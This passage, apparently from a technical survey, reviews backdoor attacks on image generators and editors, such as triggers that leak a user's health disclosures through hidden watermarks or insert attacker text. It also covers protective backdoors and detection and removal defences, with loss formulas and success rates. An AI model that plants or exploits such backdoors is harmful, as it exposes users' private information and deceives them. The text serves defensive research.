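Two studies from the same group cover unified models, which handle text and pictures in one conversation. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *The Poisoned Conversation*, attacked OmniGen2 and BAGEL, which generate pictures by diffusion and can also edit them. The trigger was something personal that the user had said earlier in the chat, such as "I have depression", and it made the model put an invisible watermark in a later, unrelated picture. Anyone with the right decoder who found the picture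 online could learn what the user had said.

The attack first trains a network to hide a 48-bit message in a picture's latent, then trains an adapter to produce the marked latent after a chat containing the trigger and the normal latent after any other chat. Across 13 triggers, the decoder caught 70% of marked pictures on average and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. Detection varied widely by trigger. On OmniGen2, the decoder caught every picture that followed a mention of depression, even with three unrelated exchanges in between, but only 59% to 80% of those that followed a mention of pregnancy.

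A false-alarm rate of 1% is also less useful when disclosures are rare. If one user in 100 had mentioned the topic and the decoder flagged 70% of their pictures, about 59% of all flagged pictures would belong to people who had never mentioned it. An attacker would need several pictures from the same person to be confident.

Every test chat ended with a request for a new picture, so there are no results for edits. This target might transfer well to editing because a faint mark, unlike a cat or a teapot, doesn't conflict with preserving the user's photo. The finding also means that an editor's trigger could be earlier in the conversation, since a unified model reads all of it and not just the latest instruction.

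The other study, *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026), examines an attack on Liquid and Janus-Pro. Unlike diffusion models, these autoregressive models have no denoiser and generate a picture one token at a time, as a language model writes text. The attack made a word such as "proud" produce a picture with a rainbow flag, followed by text with a message the attacker had chosen. Because the model reads its own picture before it writes, the team trained it to link the word to the picture and the picture to the message.

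Poisoning 1% of 10,000 training examples was enough to plant this backdoor. Depending on the target, 20% to 90% of triggered prompts produced both the picture and the message on Janus-Pro, and 28% to 57% did on Liquid. The rate was lowest for a pear logo on both models.

When the team controlled the training instead, Liquid's results improved to between 43% and 65%, but Janus-Pro's fell to between 35% and 41%. More control over training therefore didn't always produce a stronger backdoor, although the targets also differed partly between the two setups.

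These were again requests for new pictures. The second link still matters for tools that accept photos, because a picture of the target concept can activate the message without the trigger word. Someone who uploads an innocent photo containing a rainbow flag might receive the attacker's text.

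## Can a backdoor protect pictures or models?

Backdoors can protect both pictures and models, but only under narrow conditions. Marking a photo can stop people editing it, because an editor with the matching backdoor returns a blank picture when it detects the mark. A developer who wants to be able to prove theft can plant a backdoor in a model before release and later test whether a suspect model responds to the trigger. Both methods have worked in experiments. But a marked photo is safe only from editors that have the backdoor, and nobody appears to have shown that a backdoor planted in an editor to prove ownership survives when a thief trains the copy further.

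### How GuardDoor blocks edits

Chen and colleagues suggest blocking edits with their hidden watermarks, which requires fine-tuning the editor to respond to them. *GuardDoor* (Zeng, Cao and Lin, 2025) retrains only the image encoder, so the backdoor acts before the denoiser runs.

The editor's provider marks a photo by passing it through an autoencoder, which compresses and then rebuilds it. The copy looks almost the same but differs in fine detail, and that difference is the trigger. It varies from photo to photo, so nobody can remove it by subtracting a fixed pattern. Zeng and colleagues used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the model they backdoored.

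Let $E$ and $D$ be the original encoder and decoder, so that the marked copy of a photo $x$ is $h(x)=D(E(x))$. Let $F$ be the new encoder, which starts as a copy of $E$, and let $y$ be a black picture. The loss has two parts:

$$L=\lVert D(F(x))-x\rVert+\alpha\,\lVert F(h(x))-F(y)\rVert$$

The first part keeps the encoder working normally on unmarked photos. The second pushes the latent of a marked photo towards the latent of the black picture. Zeng and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 because the second part fell quickly during training and could make the first slightly worse.

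After this training, a marked street photo reaches the denoiser as a black picture, so the denoiser has no street to edit when given the instruction "make it snow". The training doesn't change the decoder or the denoiser.

### Does the protection survive compression and noise?

Zeng and colleagues trained the encoder on 3,600 pictures, half celebrity faces and half paintings, and tested it on 400 more. They compared it with PhotoGuard and EditShield, which add an adversarial perturbation to each photo without changing the model. GPT-4o scored how thoroughly each method ruined the edit, from 0 to 10. The table also gives the PSNR between the edits of protected and unprotected versions of the same picture. A lower PSNR means stronger protection.

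| Processing before the edit | PhotoGuard, score | EditShield, score | GuardDoor, score | PhotoGuard, PSNR | GuardDoor, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 19.4 dB | 10.2 dB |
| Added noise | 5.4 | 5.9 | 9.6 | 19.6 dB | 11.0 dB |
| JPEG compression | 4.5 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 20.7 dB | 13.5 dB |
| Upscaling, then shrinking | 4.9 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 20.2 dB | 11.7 dB |
| DiffPure | 4.5 | 4.8 | 9.0 | 20.9 dB | 12.0 dB |
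| IMPRESS | 4.1 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 21.0 dB | 15.5 dB |

DiffPure and IMPRESS are tools for removing protective perturbations. Even after IMPRESS, GuardDoor scored higher than either rival protection method did without processing. On faces from a dataset not used in training, GuardDoor scored 9.9 without processing, 7.4 after JPEG compression and 6.3 after IMPRESS.

The comparison favours GuardDoor, though. The instructions to GPT-4o reserve a score of 10 for a completely black or grey picture, which is GuardDoor's target. PhotoGuard could make an edit useless and still score lower because some colour remained. PSNR has a similar bias. A fairer test would measure whether the edited picture is still usable.

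The compression and noise were also mild. The JPEG quality was 80, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, half the lowest level in the *WAVES* benchmark. Zeng and colleagues report no results for cropping, rotation or blur, the changes that most often defeated the hidden-watermark triggers.

The DiffPure and upscaling results may be weaker evidence than they look. Both tools use latent diffusion models, SDXL and the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, so the processed photo comes out of another autoencoder, which could add a new trace similar to the trigger. Running unmarked photos through the same tools would show whether this happens, but Zeng and colleagues don't report this test.

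GuardDoor marks a photo in 0.031 seconds, compared with 1.7 for EditShield and 11.8 for PhotoGuard. All three methods change the pixels by about the same amount, with a PSNR of about 28 decibels, but GuardDoor's marks are much less noticeable according to LPIPS (0.050, against 0.244 and 0.267).

### Would GuardDoor block generated pictures by mistake?

An ordinary latent diffusion model also produces its pictures with an autoencoder's decoder. A marked photo is $D(E(x))$, and a street that Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates from a latent $z$ is $D(z)$. The new encoder might therefore treat the generated street as marked and turn it black.

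Zeng and colleagues don't test this. Their unmarked test pictures were photos and paintings, and the new encoder's reconstructions of them closely matched the original encoder's, with an average PSNR of 33.7 decibels.

Research on detecting generated pictures suggests that many would be blocked. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, trained a detector to tell photos from their autoencoder copies, which is nearly the same task that GuardDoor's encoder learns. The copies came from Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder. Although the detector never trained on generated pictures, it caught 87.5% of those in a benchmark of eight generators, at a threshold meant to flag 5% of real photos. *Detecting AutoEncoder is Enough to Catch LDM Generated Images* (2024) also found that a detector doesn't need to train on generated pictures.

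The risk probably depends on which model made the picture. In a separate test without training, Pandey measured how little a picture changes when it passes through an autoencoder again. The test detected 94% to 100% of a generator's pictures when it used that generator's exact decoder, but only 7% to 42% when it used near-identical versions of the decoder.

Trained detectors seem to depend less on the exact autoencoder. The detector in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images* (2024) still worked after small changes to the autoencoder but performed poorly on images from FLUX.1-dev, whose latents have 16 channels where most versions of Stable Diffusion have four. GuardDoor on Stable Diffusion 2.1 would therefore be most likely to block pictures from that model and closely related ones.

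Mistaken blocking could be a serious problem for people who edit in several steps. The decoder that makes the marks also produces the edited pictures, so someone who adds snow to a street and then asks for a car might get a black picture the second time. The provider could add generated pictures to the unmarked training examples, but then the encoder would have to distinguish two kinds of output from the same decoder.

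Ordinary handling of pictures might reduce the problem. Resizing a picture once and saving it as a JPEG, or blurring it slightly, lowered the performance of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points. But if the same handling weakens GuardDoor's trigger, it would also weaken the protection of marked photos.

### Protecting one region without changing the model

GuardDoor blocks every edit of a marked picture. *Attack as Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) protects only a chosen region, such as a face or a logo. It works against inpainting models without changing their weights. The owner adds a faint perturbation to the photo, and the model then fails if the user's mask covers the protected region.

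Let $G$ be the inpainting model, $x$ the original photo and $p$ the disturbed one. The mask $m$ covers the protected region, $m^+$ is an enlarged mask that may cover only part of it, and $m_0$ lies outside it. The target $y$ is a solid colour. The program adjusts the disturbance to reduce three losses:

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{implant}}&=\lVert y-G(p,m)\rVert^2\\
L_{\text{incomplete}}&=\lVert y-G(p,m^+)\rVert^2\\
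L_{\text{hide}}&=\lVert G(x,m_0)-G(p,m_0)\rVert^2
\end{aligned}$$

The first makes the model fill the protected region with the solid colour. The second does the same when the mask only partly covers the region. The third keeps edits elsewhere normal, so a user can still erase litter from the background of a protected portrait. The program chooses red, green or blue as the target colour, whichever differs most from the photo's average colour.

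Zhang and colleagues tested this mainly on LaMa, a convolutional network, and MAT, a transformer. Neither model uses diffusion or takes text. The table shows their results on 50 celebrity faces, measured by CLIP-FID, where higher values mean more damage to the edit.

| Where the user edits | LaMa, original photo | LaMa, protected photo | MAT, original photo | MAT, protected photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
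| Protected region | 12.72 | 39.91 | 2.12 | 23.92 |
| Part of the protected region | 3.25 | 23.39 | 1.59 | 9.46 |
| Elsewhere | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The method clearly distinguished between regions on faces. It worked less well with MAT on photos of places, where CLIP-FID rose only from 24.73 to 29.37 and the PSNR of the filled region improved slightly.

There is much less evidence for diffusion models. Zhang and colleagues show example pictures from a latent diffusion model but give no scores. They allowed the disturbance to change each colour value by up to 13/255, about twice the limit for the other models, and acknowledge that noise becomes noticeable at that level. Even so, the results were further from the target and consisted mostly of blue pixels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that denoising removes part of the disturbance.

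This "run-time backdoor", as Zhang and colleagues call it, is an adversarial attack whose effect depends on the mask. It isn't a backdoor in the ordinary sense, because nobody trains the model to respond to the disturbance. In describing earlier work, they themselves say that backdoor attacks require training the model.

The owner doesn't need the provider's cooperation because the weights stay unchanged. However, the owner needs full access to the inpainting model to compute the disturbance, which takes about 14 seconds per picture. The disturbance may also fail on a different model.

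### A model that works only on marked pictures

*GoodDiffusion*, from June 2026, protects a model instead of a picture. Qin and colleagues trained restoration models that work only on marked photos. Half of the training examples paired a marked photo with the correct result, and the other half paired an unmarked photo with a warning picture. The owner keeps the marking network on a separate server, so a thief who copies only the restoration model gets warning pictures.

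In every test on an unmodified copy, at most 0.06% of unmarked photos produced a usable result. After 200 steps of training a substitute for the marking network, a thief still got only warnings.

The protection lowered image quality, more for some models than others. When the models filled holes in ImageNet photos, it raised one model's FID only from 14.1 to 15.2 but another's from 22.9 to 47.5.

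A thief who can retrain the model removes the protection easily. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a protected model that enlarges small photos of faces and compared it with a new model trained on the same data:

| Training steps | Unmarked photos with usable results, stolen model | FID, stolen model | FID, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 378.8 | – |
| 50 | 100% | 75.2 | 22.4 |
| 100 | 100% | 45.2 | 24.6 |
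| 200 | 100% | 22.5 | 25.2 |

Qin and colleagues argue that a thief would gain nothing, since a model trained from scratch always produces better pictures. By FID, the model trained from scratch was no longer better after 200 steps, though it still scored better on other measures. Their argument also applies only to models that are cheap to train. Training a large text-guided editor from scratch costs far more, so a thief would have a good reason to fine-tune a stolen one instead. *GoodDiffusion* includes no test on such an editor.

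### Proving that somebody copied a model

Li and colleagues propose using their inpainting backdoor as evidence of ownership. The owner plants the backdoor before releasing the model, with a picture of a hat as the target. To test a suspicious service later, an investigator sends it masked photos containing the trigger and measures how close the results are to the hat picture. The investigator doesn't need access to the service's weights.

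The average MSE from the hat was 0.026 for the marked model and 0.452 for an unmarked one. With only 50 queries, the averages were 0.022 and 0.452. Li and colleagues propose treating any model with an average below 0.1 as a copy.

These results show that the test can distinguish an unaltered copy from one unmarked model. They don't show whether the mark survives if the thief fine-tunes the copy, which a thief might do anyway to adapt it to a new use. Li and colleagues tested clean fine-tuning only on an unconditional CIFAR-10 model. After five epochs its MSE was 0.007, so the backdoor still worked, although models trained with the same trigger limit had scored between 0.002 and 0.003 without fine-tuning. That backdoor's trigger is in the starting noise, so the result is weak evidence about a trigger in a photo.

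A service's image processing could also defeat the test. The service might paste the original pixels back outside the mask. If those pixels differ from the hat as much as an unmarked model's output does, the average error over the whole picture would fall below 0.1 only if the mask covered more than about 83% of it. An investigator could avoid this by comparing only the masked region. Resizing or compressing the submitted photo could also damage the trigger.

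A dishonest accuser could also fake evidence of a backdoor. *Attack as Defense* shows that a faint disturbance can push some inpainting models towards a chosen colour without any backdoor. Someone with access to a rival's model might in the same way compute disturbances that make it produce a hat, then claim to have planted them as triggers. To rule this out, owners could deposit their trigger generator with a trusted third party before releasing the model.

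Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cert-LAS*, examined two prompt-triggered ownership marks for image generators. One, SleeperMark, became noticeably less reliable after a change to the weights of only 0.0003 in the most damaging direction. A random change had to be 30 times larger to have a noticeable effect. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore do less harm than a deliberate attempt to remove the mark.

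Qi and colleagues also found that both triggers stood out when a language model checked the prompts for words that didn't fit their context. The triggers scored about 96% for suspiciousness, but this is less damning than it sounds, because the formula gives 73% to a word that is exactly as surprising in context as out of it. The check only examines prompts, so it would miss a faint trigger in a photo.

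Their alternative has no trigger. They train the generator so that a private classifier mislabels its pictures, and they prove that this mark survives weight changes up to a certain size. The verifier needs a copy of the suspect model, whereas Li and colleagues' test needs only the model's outputs.

A model's owner can also test for theft without planting a backdoor that could later be misused. *Membership is Ownership* (2026) tests whether a suspect diffusion model has memorised private pictures from the owner's training data. The method compares the suspect model with public models and requires a p-value below one in a million on each of two tests. The paper reports that the method still works after a thief fine-tunes the model or alters its weights.

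### Protection depends on the provider

Someone who wants to edit a photo marked for GuardDoor can use another editor. Anyone who has downloaded the protected model can more easily replace its encoder with the public Stable Diffusion 2.1 encoder, which restores the original editor because GuardDoor changes nothing else. The method therefore makes more sense for an online service that keeps its weights private than for the published models Zeng and colleagues describe.

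Methods that change only the picture avoid this dependence on providers. *VETO* computes a disturbance for FLUX.2, a recent editor, that also works on fine-tuned versions and a smaller model from the same family. A single disturbance can also protect a picture from both FLUX.2 and an unrelated editor, FIBO-EDIT. But image processing still weakens the disturbance, and this weakness was Zeng and colleagues' main reason for involving the provider.

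*MIRAGE* (2026) exploits the safety filters that commercial editors apply before generating anything. It alters a harmless photo so that the filter wrongly classifies it as forbidden content and the service refuses to edit it. This worked more than 88% of the time on several commercial services and required no help from their providers. A provider could probably undo the protection by improving its filter.

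### Leaked triggers and false alarms

The harm from a leaked trigger depends on what the backdoor does. GuardDoor's trigger isn't really secret, because anyone can add it to a picture by passing the picture through the public autoencoder. A prankster could mark a news agency's photos this way and recirculate them. Anyone who then tried to crop or brighten them with the protected editor would get black pictures. Chen and colleagues' watermarks have a similar weakness, since every marked photo contains the same message. Anyone who extracted it from one photo with a public watermarking network could hide it in others.

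If the marking network in *GoodDiffusion* leaked, it would unlock every stolen copy of the model. If the trigger generator in Li and colleagues' ownership test leaked, a thief could train the stolen copy to ignore the triggers. A stranger could also use the generator to make the legitimate model produce hats for other people, if the stranger could alter their photos after masking.

Protective backdoors also complicate the search for hostile ones. GuardDoor and an attack that blanks out marked photos have the same kind of trigger and the same target, and the weights contain no record of who planted the backdoor or why. A detector that works on one should flag the other. A user who cleans a downloaded editor as a precaution may remove its protection, and a supplier caught with a hostile backdoor can claim that it was protective. Providers could describe their backdoor publicly so that others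 can check it, but a precise description of the trigger would also help people remove it from marked photos or add it to other people's photos.

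## Do existing defences work on editing models?

At least one defence works on an editing model. *DADet* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) detected 99% of triggered photos in a test against Li and colleagues' inpainting backdoor. Most other defences have been tested only on unconditional models or text-to-image generators. Many also inspect an input other than the user's photo, such as the starting noise, so they would miss a trigger in the photo.

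Some defences check a whole model before anyone uses it, some check each input as it arrives, and some try to repair a model that already has a backdoor.

### Searching the starting noise for a trigger

*Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) detects and removes backdoors in unconditional models. The team included all three BadDiffusion authors. The defender needs the model's weights but doesn't have to know the trigger or the target.

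Elijah begins with trigger inversion. When a backdoor's trigger is in the noise, the denoiser has learned to predict the random noise plus a share of the trigger. Over many draws the random noise averages out to zero, and the share of the trigger remains. Elijah therefore searches for a pattern $\tau$ that has this effect at the first and noisiest step, $T$:

$$L(\tau)=\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,T)\right]-\lambda\tau\,\big\rVert$$

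Here $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise and $\lambda$ is the share. An and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, and detection was best at 0.5, which is also roughly the trigger's share in BadDiffusion's loss at the noisiest step.

Next, Elijah adds the recovered pattern to random noise and generates 16 pictures. A backdoored model should produce nearly the same picture each time. A clean model usually produces poor, varied pictures, because its training never included noise shifted in this way. To tell the two apart, Elijah measures the average distance between pairs of pictures, which is small when the pictures match, and the average difference between neighbouring pixels, which is large when the pictures are noisy.

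An and colleagues tested 151 clean and 296 backdoored models. They trained a classifier on clean models and on models backdoored with a different attack from the one being tested, and it was 98% to 100% accurate. A threshold on the distance between images, set to flag 5% of clean models, was 92% to 100% accurate.

To remove the backdoor, Elijah keeps a frozen copy of the model, $\epsilon_f$, and retrains the original with three losses:

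$$L=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\rVert+\lVert\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon)-\epsilon_f(\epsilon)\rVert+L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The first loss trains the denoiser to treat noise with the pattern like noise without it. The second keeps the denoiser's response to clean noise unchanged, and the third is the ordinary denoising loss on clean pictures, which can come from the backdoored model itself. Without the third loss, the attacker's trigger stopped working after 20 updates, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target. With all three, the ASR fell by at least 96% for every type of attack, and FID rose by an average of 3%.

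### How two claims about inpainting can both be true

An and colleagues report that Elijah also detected and removed the backdoor in a BadDiffusion model used for inpainting, but they give no figures. Li and colleagues argue that Elijah cannot work against their inpainting attack. Both claims can be true because, of the two attacks, only BadDiffusion's shifts the noise, as explained earlier.

Elijah tests the denoiser's response to that shift directly, so it doesn't need a damaged photo and runs the same way whether people use the model to generate pictures or repair them.

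Suppose the trigger changes one pixel by 0.2, and $\lambda$ is 0.5:

| Where the trigger is | Pattern added to the noise, $\tau$ | Denoiser's average prediction | $\lambda\tau$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the noise | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| In the noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the photo | 0.2 | about 0.2 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| In the photo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row assumes that the denoiser responds to shifted noise as an ideal clean denoiser would. At the noisiest step, its input is almost entirely noise, so it predicts nearly all of it to be noise.

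Elijah searches for a trigger in the noise by starting from a random pattern and minimising a loss. An empty pattern gives a loss of about zero in any model. A trigger in the noise creates a second solution, which the search has a chance of finding because it starts from a random pattern. A trigger in the photo creates no second solution, so the search can end at the empty pattern with a loss of about zero. This result shows only that Elijah found no trigger in the noise. The defender would also have to supply a photo to run the search, and a clean photo leaves the backdoor inactive.

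Li and colleagues argue for this but don't report testing Elijah on their inpainting model. They did test it on one of their unconditional CIFAR-10 models, where it recovered a noisy, incorrect pattern. With that pattern, the model produced only black pictures instead of the hat. They conclude that Elijah failed completely.

That conclusion may be too strong. Sixteen identical black images have no distance between them and no difference between neighbouring pixels, so Elijah's thresholds should flag the model as backdoored. Li and colleagues don't report whether Elijah flagged it. An and colleagues found that the recovered pattern usually differs from the real trigger, and they don't consider this a problem. It does matter for removal, because retraining against the wrong pattern would probably leave the real trigger working.

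### Could a defender search the photo instead?

*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that Elijah failed to identify backdoors effectively in the paper's own experiments. The paper's method makes no assumption about how the denoiser responds to a trigger. It searches for a pattern in the noise that makes the generated pictures resemble one another, and flags the model if at least half of them are near-duplicates. The paper reports almost 100% accuracy on 177 clean and 196 backdoored models, all unconditional.

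Clean models also have patterns that make their pictures less varied, but these usually produce random noise or a blank picture. Diff-Cleanse therefore penalises patterns that produce pictures with far too much or too little detail, so it could miss a backdoor with a blank target, such as GuardDoor's black picture.

TERD, another inversion method, reconstructs a trigger and uses it to check both models and individual noise inputs. It too looks for the trigger in the noise, and it missed every TooBad model.

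The idea behind Diff-Cleanse could transfer to editors if the search moved to the photo. A defender would look for a faint change $\delta$ that makes edits of different photos come out the same:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert S(x_i+\delta,c_i)-S(x_j+\delta,c_j)\rVert$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are different photos, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their instructions, and $S$ is the finished edit. This should work best for a trigger that is the same in every photo, such as a white square. The simulated theft in *GoodDiffusion* suggests that it would probably work badly for triggers computed separately for each photo.

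A successful search for a trigger wouldn't prove that the editor has a backdoor, since the pattern might be an adversarial one. The defender would need to run the same search on clean editors and check whether the suspect editor needed a much smaller change.

### Retraining, pruning and clipping

The simplest way to try to remove a backdoor is to train the model further on clean data. Li and colleagues' backdoor in an unconditional model still worked after this, as described earlier. An and colleagues got a similar result with BadDiffusion. Its ASR stayed close to 100% after they fine-tuned the model on 10% of the clean training data.

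Li and colleagues tested two more defences on unconditional models. One was adversarial neuron pruning, which disturbs a network's neurons to find those that a backdoor relies on. The disturbed model was supposed to reveal the attacker's target, a hat, but it collapsed and produced black or meaningless pictures. Their MSE from the hat was 0.19 to 0.28, about the same as for a clean model's pictures in the BadDiffusion experiments. Li and colleagues don't report whether removing the suspicious neurons would have disabled the backdoor.

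The other defence was clipping, which limits pixel values to the range from −1 to 1 during sampling. It had worked against BadDiffusion, but against Li and colleagues' trigger it raised the MSE between the output and the hat image only from 0.0031 to 0.0035 at a poison rate of 5%, and it made no difference at 40%.

None of these tests included the inpainting model, so they don't show that the attack on it resists fine-tuning, pruning or clipping. Clipping would probably fail there too, because it changes the image being generated and not the marked photo. It is harder to predict whether fine-tuning or pruning would work. The denoiser has to detect a faint pattern in the photo, and it could do this with a few neurons that a defender could remove or with many that are also necessary for ordinary inpainting.

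Pruning whole channels (groups of related weights) can remove backdoors from unconditional models. Jiang and colleagues first reconstruct a trigger, then remove the channels that respond strongly to it. Removing 1% to 2% of the channels was usually enough. When they removed individual weights instead, the backdoor often returned after fine-tuning. To use this method on an editing model, defenders would first need a working way to reconstruct its trigger.

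Guo and colleagues tested defences on editing models. They report that TrojanEdit's ASR stayed above 85% after they reduced image quality to 60%, and also after they pruned 10% of the neurons.

The compression result is unsurprising because compressing the photo doesn't change the "!" in the instruction, and a solid white square is much coarser than the detail that compression removes. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether fainter photo triggers would survive, although hidden watermarks also mostly survived JPEG compression.

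The pruning result is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues describe fine-pruning as removing neurons with high activation. Standard fine-pruning removes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs, since a backdoor may be using them, and then retrains the model. Guo and colleagues mention no retraining and stop pruning at 10%. Their result shows that the backdoor survives light pruning, but not that it would survive the standard method.

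### Checking the words

Several defences for text-to-image models look for a suspicious word in the prompt. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, and *BlackMirror* describe three of them:

- T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. A trigger tends to make the maps of different words look alike. T2IShield can also identify the trigger word and edit the model to remove its effect.
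- NaviT2I hides words in the prompt and measures how much the activity of the denoiser's neurons changes at the first step. Hiding a trigger should cause an unusually large change.
- Textual perturbation replaces words with synonyms or alters individual characters, in the hope of breaking the trigger before the model receives it.

For an editor with a text trigger, all three are reasonable starting points. Textual perturbation might even stop a backdoor that needs both a patch and "!", because changing the punctuation would disable half of the trigger. But an editing instruction is often only a few words long, so replacing a word is more likely to change what the user asked for.

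If the trigger is in the photo, textual perturbation leaves it intact and T2IShield has no trigger word to find. The attention maps that T2IShield examines might still look unusual when the model ignores "make it snow" and draws a cat. However, Yu and colleagues consider T2IShield inapplicable to models that take a conditioning image, and nobody appears to have tested it on a backdoored editor.

NaviT2I would probably be less likely to flag a triggered photo than a clean one, because it checks for large changes when a word is hidden. Li and colleagues trained their model to make the same prediction with and without the text when the trigger is present, so hiding the word "snow" should change very little.

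A defender could turn this around and look for inputs where the instruction has almost no effect:

$$\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_I,c_T)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_I,\varnothing)\rVert$$

InstructPix2Pix already computes both predictions for guidance, so this check would add almost no computation. It is only a suggestion, and it would miss a black-and-white backdoor that still adds the snow. It could also flag a harmless instruction that asks for a tiny change.

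### Checking the finished picture

Some detectors need only the model's outputs, which suits people who use an editor through an online service. UFID, for example, makes small changes to an input, generates several pictures and flags the input if they are too similar. This works when the backdoor always produces the same picture, but works badly when it changes one object, because the rest of the picture still varies.

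UFID could also raise false alarms in an editor. Edits of the same street photo should look alike because they all show the same street, so a detector calibrated on text-to-image pictures might flag almost every clean edit.

*BlackMirror* compares the contents of the picture with the prompt in two stages:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the picture several times, and *BlackMirror* keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists. Objects that are in only one of the two final lists are suspicious.
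2. *BlackMirror* removes some of the correctly drawn objects from the prompt and generates more pictures. If a suspicious object keeps appearing, or a missing one stays missing, it flags the input.

The second stage is necessary because ordinary models often add things nobody requested. For example, a model might add a tree to one picture of a dog but not the next. If a trigger turns dogs into cats, however, the cat should keep appearing when the rest of the prompt changes. *BlackMirror* runs similar checks for added patches and styles.

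An editor would need a different list of expected objects, since "make it snow" doesn't mention the cars and lamp posts that should remain. The list would have to combine the photo with the instruction:

$$O_{\text{expected}}=(O_{\text{photo}}\cup O_{\text{added}})\setminus O_{\text{removed}}$$

For a photo of cars and lamp posts, the expected objects would be cars, lamp posts and snow. If the result showed only a cat, the cat would be unexpected and the three expected objects would be missing.

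The second stage would also have to change, because the defender must vary the input without removing a trigger whose location is unknown. To test for a photo trigger, they could keep the photo and try instructions such as "make it rain" or "make it night". To test for a text trigger, they could keep the instruction and change the photo. A backdoor that needs both triggers would pass these tests if each change removed one of them. The defender would then have to keep the photo and vary only part of the instruction.

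Even a successful check wouldn't always identify the cause. Against CuePoison, for example, an adapted *BlackMirror* might correctly flag the logo but wrongly attribute it to the editor.

### Checking the noise predictions

*Backdoor Sentinel* is designed for an auditor who cannot obtain a company's model weights but can get a record of the noise predictions the model makes during generation. It measures how much the prediction changes from one step to the next:

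$$\Delta_t=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

The changes are steady for clean prompts, but a trigger often causes a jump at some steps. The auditor uses 500 clean prompts to find the normal average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for each step, then flags an input if any checked step exceeds

$$\mu_t+k_t\sigma_t$$

The multiplier $k_t$ ranges from 2.5, for steps where clean predictions vary most, to 6, for steps where they vary least. It changes by step because using a low multiplier throughout would cause too many false alarms over a whole run, and using a high one would miss triggers at the early steps.

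*Backdoor Sentinel* compares its detector with three others on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows accuracy, and the last column covers five attacks, including two not shown separately. T2IShield has two versions, and its figures are for the one with the higher average.

| Detector | BadT2I, one-token trigger | EvilEdit | VillanDiffusion | Average of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | 50.9% | 49.1% | 72.4% | 56.5% |
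| UFID | 50.9% | 54.2% | 91.9% | 64.5% |
| NaviT2I | 91.4% | 63.4% | 93.9% | 75.1% |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 93.8% | 74.4% | 96.2% | 86.1% |

If half of the inputs contain triggers, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so T2IShield was practically useless against the first two attacks. All four detectors did best against VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture. This is mildly encouraging for editing models, because VillanDiffusion's text attack and Li and colleagues' inpainting attack both train the denoiser to predict ordinary noise as it generates a fixed picture, so they might leave similar traces in its predictions.

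To use the method on an editor, the auditor would need a new baseline from clean pairs of photos and instructions. This baseline would have to cover both small corrections and complete changes of scene, which might make the normal range so wide that it hides some triggers. The auditor would also have to choose which predictions to record, because InstructPix2Pix makes three at each step. The prediction that uses only the photo could be especially useful, since an unusual jump there couldn't come directly from a text trigger.

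*Backdoor Sentinel* also includes a repair method. It starts with one flagged prompt, and a language model writes 100 longer versions that keep the original wording and therefore the trigger. A second model that doesn't respond to the trigger generates pictures of what the prompts actually describe. The repair then fine-tunes the backdoored model only at the steps where the detector found jumps, using two losses:

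$$L=\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c)-\epsilon\rVert^2+\lambda\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{ref},t},t,c),\ \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{bad},t},t,c)\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{ref},t}$ is a noisy version of the second model's picture, $x_{\text{bad},t}$ is a noisy version of the backdoored model's, and $c$ is the prompt with the trigger. The first loss trains the model to draw what the prompt describes. The second pushes the model's predictions for the two pictures apart, to disrupt the path that leads to the target.

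Across four attacks, the repair reduced the average ASR from 84.9% to 1.5%, while FID on clean prompts barely changed. Without the second loss, the average ASR was still 39.2%.

A defender could apply the same approach to an editing model by keeping a flagged photo, varying the instruction and using a different, clean editor to produce the correct results. But if the triggers differ from photo to photo, training on one marked photo might not disable the other triggers, so the defender would probably need many marked photos.

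### A detector that works on the inpainting attack

*DADet* inspects the user's photo and the first few steps of generation. Yu and colleagues start the model from three different samples of random noise and run only two of the 50 sampling steps. From each prediction they estimate the finished picture $P_i$, using the same formula that Chen and colleagues used for their second loss. The score multiplies two measures:

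$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\lVert P_i-x_c\rVert^2,\qquad H=\sum_{i<j}\cos(P_i,P_j),\qquad \text{score}=D\cdot H$$

Here $x_c$ is the conditioning image and $n$ is the number of pixel values. $D$ is large when the estimates differ from the photo, and $H$ is large when they resemble one another. If a marked street photo triggers the hat, all three estimates should already show a blurry hat, so $D$ and $H$ are both high. With a clean photo, the estimates should fit the surroundings and vary more.

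This is visible so early because the formula, like Chen and colleagues' loss, greatly magnifies any change in the predicted noise at the noisiest steps.

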